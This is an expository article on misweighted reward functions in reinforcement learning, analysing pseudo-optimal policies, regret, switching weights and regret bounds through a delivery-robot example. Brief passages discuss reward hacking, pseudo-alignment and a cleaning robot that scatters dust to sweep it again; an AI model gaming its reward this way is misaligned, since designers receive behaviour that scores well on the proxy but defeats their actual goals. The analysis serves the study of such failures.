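# Pseudo-Optimal and Optimal Policies Under Misspecified Reward Weights, and When Approximate Solutions Are Acceptable

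## Reward weights, the true objective and pseudo-optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Designers often have several goals, such as finishing quickly and using little energy. They combine these into one reward by multiplying each goal by a number, its reward weight, and adding the results. The weight sets how much that goal counts. If the weights differ from the trade-off the designers actually want, the agent can earn the highest possible reward and still do worse by the designers' standards than it could have. Its behaviour is then pseudo-optimal, meaning that it is optimal for the reward used in training but suboptimal for the objective that the reward was supposed to express.

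Researchers usually model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot, say, its position and battery charge) and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

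$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. If a task is certain to end, such as a single delivery, we can set the discount factor γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

A reward with several goals in it has a convenient form. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the reward for a step as r = w·φ. Here φ is a list of measured quantities, the features, w is a list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add". The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come outside the sum, and the value of a policy π is

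$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \psi(\pi),$$

where ψ(π) lists the feature totals: the expected (discounted) amount of each quantity that the policy accumulates. This splits the problem in two. The feature totals depend on the environment and the policy, and the weights depend only on what somebody decided to reward. Barreto and colleagues wanted the split so that an agent could reuse what it had learned when the reward changed, and they compared a new w to a change in the prices of goods from a production line that itself stays much the same. The factory can make exactly what it could make before, but a different mix may now be the most profitable.

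### A delivery robot with three policies

Take a robot that carries parcels and has three policies to choose from. Driving slowly takes 10 minutes and 2 units of energy, driving normally takes 6 minutes and 5 units, and driving fast takes 4 minutes and 12 units. Its designers regard one unit of energy as worth one minute, so the true cost of a delivery is minutes + 1 × energy. Somebody then sets the weight on energy to 0.2 in the reward used for training. (Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so the lowest cost is the highest reward.)

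| Policy | Minutes | Energy units | True cost (energy weight 1) | Proxy cost (energy weight 0.2) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10.4 | 1 |
| Normal | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | 12 | 16 | 6.4 | 5 |

Driving at normal speed has the lowest true cost, but driving fast has the lowest cost under the function used in training, so an agent that learns well will drive fast. Each delivery then has a true cost of 16, when 11 was possible. The loss of 5 is in minutes and covers both time and energy, because the designers converted energy use into minutes.

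The true objective is what the designers want maximised, including the trade-off they would endorse between its parts. The proxy reward is the reward function they use to train the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the true objective. For example, engineers who care about the well-being of a recommender system's users may have to rely on clicks and watch time. The robot's proxy includes both of the right goals, correctly measured, but gets their relative importance wrong. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting and treat it as one of several kinds of reward error. In their example, a traffic controller's true reward combines commute time with acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions), and its proxy penalises acceleration too little.

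A proxy-optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the proxy reward. There may be several, since policies can tie; *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same observation about optimal policies in general. A pseudo-optimal policy is a proxy-optimal policy that falls short of the best achievable value on the true objective. The size of the shortfall is the regret:

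$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi),$$

with both values computed from the true weights. So a policy is pseudo-optimal exactly when it is proxy-optimal and its regret is above zero. A wrong weight doesn't guarantee that. Had the designers trained the robot with an energy weight of 0.5, the three costs would have been 11, 8.5 and 10, normal would still have come first, and the error would have done no harm.

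*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) uses regret in the same way, for a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest proxy score and is then judged on the true one. Elsewhere in learning theory, regret more often covers a whole history of decisions. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines it by comparing the sequence of policies a learner uses while learning with the best single policy in hindsight. In that sense, a robot that tried slow on Monday and fast on Tuesday and has driven normally since would have a total regret of 6, though its current policy has a regret of 0. Only the current policy's regret matters for whether that policy is pseudo-optimal.

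Computing a policy's regret requires both its true score and the best true score any policy could have reached, which is rarely known outside toy problems. Pan and colleagues trained agents on proxy rewards in simulators and could score them on a true reward because they had written both functions themselves. They report whether the true score drops as agents become more capable, which compares trained agents with each other but does not measure their distance from the optimum. For most real tasks, even the true score is a matter of judgement, because the designers have never written down their objective.

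The definition does not specify how the proxy is wrong. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent that must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. After each success, it faces a very long wait before it can try again. Suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. The proxy-optimal policy is then to stay there forever, with a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. That policy is also pseudo-optimal, though the designers' mistake was to reward a means as if it were an end.

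### Relative weights and units

Only the ratio between weights affects which policy is best. Multiply both of the robot's proxy weights by 5, so that a minute costs 5 and a unit of energy costs 1, and the costs become 52, 35 and 32. The order hasn't changed, and fast still wins. An energy weight of "1" is therefore neither right nor wrong until one knows the weight on time. (The overall scale can still matter to a particular learning algorithm, whose step sizes may suit rewards of one magnitude better than another, but it does not alter which policy is optimal.)

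Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Van Roy notes that preferences between policies don't depend on the scale or shift of the reward, but he is working with average reward per step over an endless run, where every policy collects an added constant at the same rate. Deliveries end, and slow ones last longer, so they collect more of the constant. Suppose an engineer adds 0.5 to the correct reward for every minute the robot is on the road. The true costs of 12, 11 and 16 become 7, 8 and 14, and the robot now drives slowly. The bonus has the same effect as cutting the weight on time from 1 to 0.5.

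A weight also has units. The 1 in "minutes + 1 × energy" means one minute per unit of energy, so it has to change when the units of time or energy do. If a new sensor reports energy in units ten times as large, the three policies use 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 units, and the weight should rise to 10 minutes per unit. If the weight stays at 1, the costs become 10.2, 6.5 and 5.2, and the fast policy is chosen, with the same regret of 5 as before. Switching from minutes to seconds without converting the weight has the same result. If the energy unit is instead ten times smaller and the weight stays at 1, the costs are 30, 56 and 124, and the slowest policy is chosen.

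So it is hard to judge a weight by looking at it. "Is 0.2 a reasonable weight?" has no answer until it is restated as a trade, such as whether to spend five units of energy to save one minute. At 0.2 minutes per unit, that trade just breaks even, but these designers would refuse it because they value a unit at a full minute.

### Bad learning and bad rewards

An agent can also fall short when its reward is correct. Even with the correct weight of 1, the robot may settle on the slow policy, which has a regret of 1, if training stops too early. The problem is then in the learning, and the natural remedy is more training or a better algorithm.

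How reliable that cure is depends on the setting. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the actions that look best by that estimate. *Reliable Critics* (2025) notes that when policy iteration stores its value estimates in a table, its successive policies improve steadily and converge to the optimal one. Large problems need function approximation, typically a neural network that estimates the values, and this makes learning unreliable. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also stresses that convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy only under stated conditions. A claim that a large network is proxy-optimal is therefore nearly always an idealisation. The usual evidence, that further training has stopped raising the proxy score, is much weaker than proof of optimality.

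The robot that drives fast because of the 0.2 weight has the opposite problem. No policy scores higher on its reward, so more training would change nothing. To get normal driving, the designers have to change the reward or override the resulting policy.

An agent can also have both faults. Suppose the designers train the robot with the 0.2 weight, but it never discovers fast driving and settles on normal. It falls 0.6 short of the best proxy score, yet its regret on the true objective is zero. Even a robot stuck on slow, which falls 4.0 short on the proxy, has a regret of only 1, against 5 for the robot that learned properly. Poor learning can therefore limit the harm from a poor reward, but only while the learning stays poor. The two faults don't always offset each other. If the weight on energy had been too high instead of too low, a badly trained robot might still have ended up on fast,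 the worst of the three speeds on the true objective.

A robot that drives fast may have learned the wrong reward well or the right reward badly, and its driving alone doesn't show which. To find out, an evaluator needs its score on each reward function. If the robot was trained on a proxy with a weight of 0.2 and gets the highest possible score on it, the weight needs to change. If it was trained with the correct weight, it scores 5 below the optimum on its own training reward and needs more training. This check takes a minute with three policies, but nobody can list all the alternatives for a neural network, so the evaluator has to infer the cause from evidence.

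### The label, and how it differs from "pseudo-aligned"

"Pseudo-optimal" is a descriptive label here, not an established technical term in reinforcement learning. Control engineers have an established but different use for it in model order reduction, which replaces a large mathematical model of a system with a smaller one that behaves similarly. Zulfiqar, Sreeram and Du (2019), in *Frequency-weighted H2-Pseudo-optimal Model Order Reduction*, apply it to reduced models that satisfy only a subset of the conditions for a local optimum. Those models are partially optimal under the intended criterion, whereas the delivery robot's policy is fully optimal under a misspecified one.

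The nearest established term is "reward hacking", which Pan and colleagues use for the gaming of misspecified reward functions. The term fits the robot awkwardly, because the robot exploits no loophole and only makes the trade it was told to make. Formal definitions also vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same kind of policy, one that maximises the proxy and does poorly on the true reward, but it defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action for which the proxy reward is much larger than the true one. Whether this definition applies depends on the scale of the proxy. If we treat each delivery as a single action and multiply the robot's proxy by 10, the proxy costs become 104, 70 and 64. The proxy reward is then below the true reward for every policy, so the definition no longer applies, even though the robot still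 drives fast. Rescaling the proxy does not change regret, which depends only on the robot's policy and the true weights.

"Pseudo-aligned" concerns a different gap from "pseudo-optimal", despite the similar names. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective, and the criterion used in training the base objective. The model is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on future data. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If it is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may turn out to have learned to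 reach red things instead of doors.

A pseudo-optimal policy needs no internal objective. The delivery robot could be a motor controller that training has left set to "fast". Anyone who works out the true cost can also find the robot's fault in the training environment, whereas a pseudo-aligned model looks fine in training and diverges later. Misweighting is part of what Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem, the gap between the designers' intentions and the base objective. They call the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem.

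The word "proxy" also has two meanings here. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a forum post based on the same paper, lists "proxy alignment" as a kind of pseudo-alignment. There, the proxy is the model's internal objective, which stands in for the training reward. The post's example is a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the number of dusty floors it sweeps, so it will scatter the dust in order to sweep it up again. In the delivery robot example, the proxy is the training reward itself, which stands in for what the designers want.

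Both faults can occur in one machine. Suppose training with the 0.2 weight produces a delivery robot whose internal objective is to arrive as soon as possible, regardless of energy use. Among slow, normal and fast it picks fast, which is also the best choice under the proxy reward, so its training scores can't reveal the difference between the two objectives. If a software update then adds a sprint mode that takes 3 minutes and 30 units of energy, the robot will sprint. The true cost rises from 16 to 33 and the proxy cost from 6.4 to 9.0, so the robot is no longer optimal even under the reward it was trained on.

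## Why a wrong weight changes the policy

Energy weights of 0.5 and 0.2 are both too low for the delivery robot, but only the weight of 0.2 did harm, leading to a regret of 5 on every trip. Drawing the policies instead of tabulating them helps show why.

### Policies as points

If we plot minutes on the horizontal axis and energy on the vertical axis, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its feature totals. Slow is at (10, 2), normal is at (6, 5) and fast is at (4, 12). Changing the weights can change which point is best, but it doesn't move the points.

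If a minute and a unit of energy have equal weight, all the points with a total cost of 16 lie on the line minutes + energy = 16, which passes through fast. The points with a cost of 12 lie on a parallel line nearer the origin, which passes through slow. As the line slides towards the origin, the last policy it touches is normal, which has the lowest cost, 11. Changing the energy weight w tilts the line. Its slope is −1/w, so it gets steeper as w falls. At w = 0.2 it is so steep that the last policy it touches is fast.

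The same picture works for rewards, with the signs reversed. The weights are an arrow from the origin to (−1, −w), pointing down and to the left, at right angles to the lines of equal cost. The value w·ψ is the arrow's length multiplied by how far the point ψ lies along the arrow's direction, so the optimal policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) makes the general point that finding an optimal policy's feature totals means maximising a linear function over the set of totals that policies can reach.

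Randomised policies fill the space between the points. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery and drives fast on heads and normally on tails, its expected totals are 5 minutes and 8.5 units of energy, halfway between the points for those two speeds. Other probabilities give the rest of the line segment, and mixtures of all three speeds fill in a triangle. The achievable set is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Mixing never beats the best single speed, because the weighted total for a mixture is an average of the weighted totals for the speeds in it, so at least one corner of the triangle is optimal whatever the weights.

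Real problems have far more than three policies. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign an action to every state, but the set of achievable feature totals still has flat sides and corners. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often (with discounting) it takes each action in each state. They show that every achievable list is a mixture of the lists for deterministic policies, which never randomise. A policy's feature totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the set of achievable totals is a projection of the set of achievable lists and also has flat sides. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the achievable set is a convex polytope (a polygon, if there are two features) when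 later rewards are discounted. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same for long-run averages. In both settings, the corners come from deterministic policies.

Each corner is optimal for a whole range of weights, because the arrow can turn some way before another corner lies further along it. Some of those ranges don't matter in practice because they require a negative weight on a return that designers want more of. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two returns and four policies, at (0, 4), (1/2, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 0). If both weights are positive, the second policy is always better than the first, and the third is always better than the fourth. The first or fourth could be the only optimum only if one of the weights were negative. For positive weights, one of the other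 two policies is always optimal, and they tie when the weight on the second return is 1/4 of the weight on the first.

### The robot's switching weights

A weight at which two policies tie on the proxy reward, so that a small change alters which one is optimal, is a switching weight. To find the robot's, keep the weight on time at 1 and set the costs of neighbouring corners equal:

$$6 + 5w = 4 + 12w \;\Rightarrow\; w = \tfrac{2}{7}, \qquad\qquad 10 + 2w = 6 + 5w \;\Rightarrow\; w = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

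At these weights, the line of equal cost in the drawing lies along an edge of the triangle. Slow and fast also tie at a weight of 0.6, but normal has a lower cost than either there, so the optimal policy does not change.

| Energy weight used in training | Optimal policy | Regret (true weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 (about 0.29) | Fast | 5 |
| Between 2/7 and 4/3 | Normal | 0 |
| Above 4/3 (about 1.33) | Slow | 1 |

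An error in the weight causes no regret as long as the weight stays in the middle range, between 2/7 and 4/3. The robot follows the same policy whether the designers choose 0.3 or 1.3. Regret jumps to 1 just above 4/3 and to 5 just below 2/7, where it stays however much further the weight falls. A weight of 0.28 is therefore as bad as a weight of zero, and a small improvement in a bad weight may achieve nothing. For example, the robot still drives fast if the weight is raised from 0.1 to 0.25.

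The designers can set the energy weight more than three times too low before the policy changes, but only a third too high. Underweighting energy can nevertheless cause a loss five times as large as overweighting it, so the margins alone don't show which error is more serious.

The sizes of the jumps follow from the ties. At a switching weight s, the two policies have equal proxy costs, so whatever one saves in energy it loses in time at the rate s. The true objective prices the same energy at the true weight instead. The change in true cost on moving from one policy to the other is therefore

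$$(w_{\text{true}} - s)\,(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}),$$

where E is the energy each policy uses. Going from normal to fast gives 5/7 × 7 = 5. Going from normal to slow gives (−1/3) × (−3) = 1. The jump at the low end is larger on both counts: the switching weight is further from the true weight, and the robot's energy use changes by more.

With more features, each comparison between two policies still gives one linear inequality in the weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates a theorem by Ng and Russell (2000) that the weights for which a policy is optimal form an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the weights on one side of a tie between two policies. For the robot, two such inequalities give the range from 2/7 to 4/3. With three features, the region is a cone with flat sides, and a designer's error can move the weights out of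 it in many directions.

Researchers usually study this region because they want to infer a reward from behaviour, which is harder when the region is large. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures the ambiguity left by a set of feedback as the volume of the weights consistent with it, so a smaller volume means the reward is identified more precisely. A large region helps a designer who has to choose the weights, because many wrong guesses still produce the right policy.

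Luo and Pappas compute such a range for a control problem. A sensor watches an unstable mechanical system, the pendubot, and decides when to send its estimate of the system's state over a radio link that delivers only 30% of packets. Sending more often reduces the receiver's estimation error but uses the channel more. The designer adds the two costs together, with a penalty λ per transmission. The optimal policies all have the same form, which is to transmit once enough time has passed since the last successful update. One of them is optimal for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1. If the right penalty were 140, a designer could be 22% too low or 27% too high and get the same policy. (Luo and Pappas see this as a drawback of weighted sums, since anyone who wants to map all the trade-offs by trying different weights will waste many of the trials.)

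*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses a convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for any linear weights. The robot's slow, normal and fast policies form such a set. So a misweighted agent that learns well picks the wrong policy from this set, one that would be right for somebody else, rather than behaving strangely. The fast policy is what a courier company would want if it really valued a unit of energy at 0.2 minutes.

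### What happens at a tie

Lowering the robot's energy weight from 0.30 to 0.28 changes the policy with the lowest proxy cost from driving normally to driving fast. The proxy cost, on which the robot trains, falls only slightly, from 7.50 to 7.36, but the true cost rises from 11 to 16. At 0.28, driving fast has a proxy cost only 0.04 lower than driving normally, but its true cost to the designers is 5 higher.

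Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that if any two reward functions differ by at most δ for every state and action, their optimal values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The paper also shows that the optimal policy has no such guarantee. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best choice, which forces a deterministic optimal policy to jump. Where the best action is unique and stays unique for all nearby rewards, the policy changes continuously, so with finitely many actions it doesn't change at all. Karwowski and colleagues show the jump in a problem with two states and two actions, where the optimal policy moves from one corner of the achievable set to another as the angle between the true and proxy rewards passes a critical value.

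How much this matters depends on how close ordinary rewards are to a tie. Xu thinks that language models are often close to one, because many different chains of reasoning can reach the same correct answer and a reward for correctness alone scores them equally. He attributes several failures to such ties, such as models ignoring a requested format. He adds that jumps can be useful, since a tiny penalty for length may be enough to choose between two otherwise equal answers. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) instead emphasizes the cases away from a tie. In its example, an agent on a line earns c times its position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, and small changes in c matter only near zero. The two accounts agree on the mathematics. Xu's theorem establishes that jumps occur at ties, but not how often a trained model is near one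 or how much a jump there would change the true value.

At the tie itself, the weights no longer determine the outcome. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) examines whether the weights alone determine the value each objective reaches, or whether those values also depend on how the optimiser reaches them. For the robot, the weights alone determine them except at 2/7 and 4/3. At exactly 2/7, a robot that uses 5 units of energy and one that uses 12 are both proxy-optimal, but the first has no regret and the second has a regret of 5. Which one the designers get could depend on the random numbers used in training.

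Entropy regularisation can remove the jump by adding a bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. Xu proves that this makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward, though behaviour also becomes more random. Suppose the robot chooses each speed with a probability proportional to exp(−cost), which is the optimal policy for one particular size of bonus. At a weight of 2/7 it drives normally 49% of the time and fast 49% of the time, with an average regret of about 2.5, and a slightly different weight would change these figures only slightly. But the robot now has some regret even with the correct weight of 1, when it drives slowly on 27% of its trips, for an average regret of about 0.3. The bonus would not be worth adding if these designers were confident that their weight was above 2/7, but it might be if they weren't.

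### When the choice is smooth

Each speed added between the existing ones also divides the jump in regret into smaller steps. Suppose the robot has a fourth speed, brisk, which takes 5 minutes and 7.5 units of energy and so has a true cost of 12.5. Brisk ties with normal at a weight of 0.4 and with fast at 2/9. The lower limit of normal's safe range therefore rises from 2/7 to 0.4, but a weight just below the new limit leads to a regret of only 1.5. The robot doesn't drive fast, with a regret of 5, until the weight falls below 2/9.

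In the limit there are no steps. Take a vehicle that has to travel one unit of distance and can choose any speed v above zero. It needs 1/v units of time and uses v² units of energy, and the cost is

$$C_w(v) = \frac{1}{v} + w v^2.$$

The achievable totals now lie along a curve instead of at separate points. To find the best speed, set the derivative of the cost to zero:

$$-\frac{1}{v^2} + 2wv = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v^3 = \frac{1}{2w} \;\Rightarrow\; v = \left(\frac{1}{2w}\right)^{1/3}.$$

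If the true weight is 1/2, the best speed is 1 and the lowest true cost is 1.5. If the designers train with a different weight, the vehicle drives at the best speed for that weight. Substituting that speed into the formula with w = 1/2 gives the vehicle's true cost.

| Training weight, relative to the true weight | Speed | True cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.15 | 2.785 | 86% |
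| Half | 1.26 | 1.587 | 5.8% |
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.500 | 0 |
| 10% too high | 0.97 | 1.501 | 0.1% |
| Double | 0.79 | 1.575 | 5.0% |
| Ten times | 0.46 | 2.262 | 51% |

Any error in the weight now changes the speed, and any change in the speed raises the true cost. Small errors raise it very little, because the true cost curve is flat at the best speed. Near v = 1 the second derivative of the true cost is 3, so a speed of 1 + δ has a true cost about 1.5δ² above the minimum. A weight that is wrong by a small fraction r shifts the speed by about r/3 in the opposite direction. The extra cost is therefore about r²/6, or r²/9 as a share of the total. Because this is second-order in r, halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

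The formula for the jumps leads to the same conclusion. Each jump is the distance between the true weight and a switching weight, multiplied by a change in energy use. When the menu is very fine, the first switching weights on either side are close to the true weight and the changes in energy use are small, so the first losses are products of two small numbers. The robot's three speeds are so far apart that neither factor is small.

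The approximation fails for large errors. For a weight ten times too low, it predicts an increase of 9%, or about 59% if r is measured on a logarithmic scale, but the actual increase is 86%. Underweighting energy is worse than overweighting it by the same factor, and the gap widens as the factor grows. This is because the energy cost grows with the square of the speed when the vehicle drives too fast, while the time grows only in proportion to 1/v when it drives too slowly. With a weight a thousand times too low, the true cost is about 50, compared with about 10 for a weight a thousand times too high. The vehicle's regret has no upper limit, whereas the robot's levels off at 5 because the robot has no faster speed.

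For a small error in the weights to have a small effect on the optimal policy, the boundary of the achievable set must be curved enough as well as smooth. Where the boundary is almost straight, a slight change in the direction of the weight vector moves the optimal point a long way, and on a perfectly straight stretch it can make the point jump from one end to the other. So a designer who knows only that the agent can vary its speed continuously can't conclude that a 10% error is harmless.

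### Which way the behaviour moves

In a problem too large to draw, nobody will know the switching weights, but designers can still predict the direction of the error for the goal whose weight they got wrong. For example, if they lower the penalty on energy and keep the other weights fixed, the optimal policy never uses less energy than before.

The proof needs two inequalities. Let A be an optimal policy when the energy weight is a, and B an optimal policy when it is b, with b lower than a. Write E for a policy's expected energy use and K for the rest of its cost, with the other weights already included. Each policy is at least as cheap as the other under its own weight:

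$$K(A) + aE(A) \le K(B) + aE(B),$$
$$K(B) + bE(B) \le K(A) + bE(A).$$

Add them. K(A) and K(B) appear on both sides and cancel, and the remaining terms rearrange to

$$(a - b)\,\bigl(E(A) - E(B)\bigr) \le 0.$$

Since a − b is positive, E(A) can't be larger than E(B). The robot and the vehicle both fit this pattern. As the weight falls, the robot uses 2, then 5, then 12 units, and the vehicle speeds up.

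The argument works for any list of options with a weighted cost, and does not require convexity, smooth curves or even a Markov decision process. The same generality is the main advantage of *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, which uses penalties of this kind to handle resource limits and does not need differentiable functions. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) derives the two-goal version from the same pair of inequalities by ruling out the alternatives one at a time.

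Engineers who schedule radio transmissions rely on this regularity. *Structure-Aware Stochastic Control for Transmission Scheduling* (2010) cites a proof that long-run transmission cost never rises as the penalty on it increases. In *Lagrange Index based Scheduling for Minimizing Age of Updates from Heterogeneous Sources* (2026), each source of updates has a threshold for transmitting, which never falls as the penalty rises. Because the threshold is a whole number, it stays constant over a range of penalties before increasing. *Staying Alive* (2013), on sensor networks that harvest their own energy, treats it as intuitively clear that a larger multiplier on the cost makes a policy more conservative. This is true if "conservative" means incurring less of the penalised cost, but it can fail under a broader meaning.

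It can fail because the proof covers only the feature whose weight changed. By the second inequality, K(B) can't exceed K(A), because B uses at least as much energy as A and b isn't negative. Lowering the energy penalty therefore never increases the total cost of the other features. With two goals, the only other feature is time, so the robot can't get slower, but with three or more, one of the other features can get worse as long as improvements in the others offset it.

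Suppose the designers also count each jolt to the parcel as one minute. With its active suspension off, the robot takes 6 minutes, uses 5 units of energy and jolts the parcel 4 times. With the suspension on, it takes 7 minutes, uses 8 units and jolts the parcel once. At an energy weight of 1, the totals are 15 with the suspension off and 16 with it on, so the robot leaves it off. At a weight of 0.5, the totals are 12.5 and 12, so the robot turns it on. Energy use rises, as it must, but the delivery also takes a minute longer. An engineer who looked only at delivery times might conclude that the energy weight had been raised.

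The guarantee weakens further when several weights change at once. For any two sets of weights w and w′, with optimal feature totals ψ and ψ′, the same addition gives (w − w′)·(ψ − ψ′) ≥ 0. The changes in weights and totals therefore agree in direction overall, but any single total can move in the opposite direction from its weight. If designers lower the penalties on energy and jolts together, the optimal policy may use less energy than before.

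The result also requires each policy to be optimal for the weights used to train it, so it can serve as a check on training. If a team lowers the energy penalty, changes nothing else, retrains the agent and finds that its expected energy use has fallen, at least one of the two agents was not optimal for its own reward. The team then has a learning problem, even if the weight is also wrong.

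## How much true value a wrong weight can cost

The robot's regret of 5 comes from a table that lists every policy and its true cost. A team training a neural network has no such table and often isn't sure of the true weights, but it can still bound the regret with two lines of algebra.

### A ceiling on regret

Let w be the true weights and ŵ the proxy weights. Let ψ* be the feature totals of the best policy on the true objective, and ψ̂ those of the trained policy. Suppose that training got within ε of the best possible proxy score. Then

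$$\text{regret} = w\cdot(\psi^*-\hat\psi) = (w-\hat w)\cdot(\psi^*-\hat\psi) + \hat w\cdot(\psi^*-\hat\psi)$$
$$\le (w-\hat w)\cdot(\psi^*-\hat\psi)+\varepsilon.$$

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantity. Its last term is the amount by which the truly best policy outscores the trained one on the proxy, which is at most ε because the trained policy is within ε of the best possible proxy score. The other terms equal the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between what the two policies do.

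We can check this on the delivery robot by counting minutes and energy as negative features, since less of each is better. Normal driving then has totals of (−6, −5) and fast driving (−4, −12), so the difference is (−2, 7). With a proxy weight of 0.2 on energy instead of 1, the weight error is (0, 0.8). The weight on time is correct, so only energy contributes to the ceiling, which is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, against an actual regret of 5. The ceiling is 7 at an energy weight of zero, 0.72 × 7 = 5.04 at 0.28, and exactly 5 at the switching weight of 2/7.

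For a fully trained agent, the ceiling exceeds the true loss by the difference in proxy cost between the truly optimal policy and the agent's policy. At a weight of 0.2, normal driving has a proxy cost of 7.0 and fast driving 6.4, so the ceiling is 0.6 above the true loss. The ceiling is therefore tightest just past a switching weight, where the truly optimal policy has only a slightly higher proxy cost than the agent's. For the vehicle that can choose any speed, the ceiling is about twice the true loss when the weight error is small. With a weight 10% too high, the ceiling is 0.0031 and the true loss is 0.0015.

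The bound accounts for poor training through ε. With the 0.2 weight, a robot that learned only to drive slowly falls 4.0 short on the proxy, so ε is 4.0. Slow driving uses less energy than normal driving, so the weight term is negative, 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4. The ceiling on regret is −2.4 + 4.0 = 1.6, and the actual regret is 1.

The designers know ŵ because they wrote it, and they can estimate ψ̂ by running the trained policy and counting minutes and energy units. They can only guess at ε, since the policy may be suboptimal even after its proxy score stops rising. They don't know w for certain, and they can't compute ψ* without it.

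Rough limits on the unknowns may be enough to bound the regret. Suppose the robot's designers are confident that the true energy weight is between 0.2 and 1, that the weight on time is right, and that every delivery uses at least 2 units of energy. If the robot is fully trained and uses 12 units, its regret is at most 0.8 × (12 − 2) = 8. This bound is well above the true regret of 5, but calculating it doesn't require finding the best policy.

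### The bound for reused policies

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that does without either policy's feature totals. They had in mind an agent that has already learned optimal policies for several sets of weights, w₁ to wₙ, and then receives a new set, w. It estimates how well each old policy would do under the new weights, and in every state it takes the action with the highest estimate from any of them. If all the estimates are within e of the truth, their Theorem 2 guarantees that

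$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+e\Bigr)$$

for every state s and action a. Here Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy: the best one for Q*, the agent's own for Q^π. The double bars mean the length of a vector, and φ_max is the greatest length the feature vector can have in a single step. Because of the minimum, only the nearest of the old weights counts.

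A misweighted robot is worse off than the agent in the theorem because it isn't given the true weights and keeps following its old policy. A lemma in the paper's supplement covers this case. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ in any step, an optimal policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other. With weighted rewards, δ is at most φ_max times the length of the weight error, so the bound is the same as in the theorem, without e. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the guarantee to rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express. There too, the largest difference in reward in any one step determines the bound, whatever its cause.

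The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the discounted total of an error of 1 repeated at every step forever. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so it is roughly the number of steps that matter, or the horizon. The factor of 2 appears because, at every step, the proxy can undervalue the best policy by δ and overvalue the trained one by δ.

The same ceiling follows from the two-line bound. No policy's feature totals can be longer than φ_max/(1 − γ), so the totals of two policies can differ by at most twice that. If we also assume that the weight error points exactly along that difference, we get Barreto and colleagues' expression.

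A proxy-optimal policy can lose exactly 2δ/(1 − γ) in true value. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays there forever. The true reward per step is δ in one room and −δ in the other, but the proxy reward is 0 in both. Both choices are optimal under the proxy, so the agent may pick the bad room and lose the full amount. Reducing the factor 2/(1 − γ) therefore requires further assumptions about the problem.

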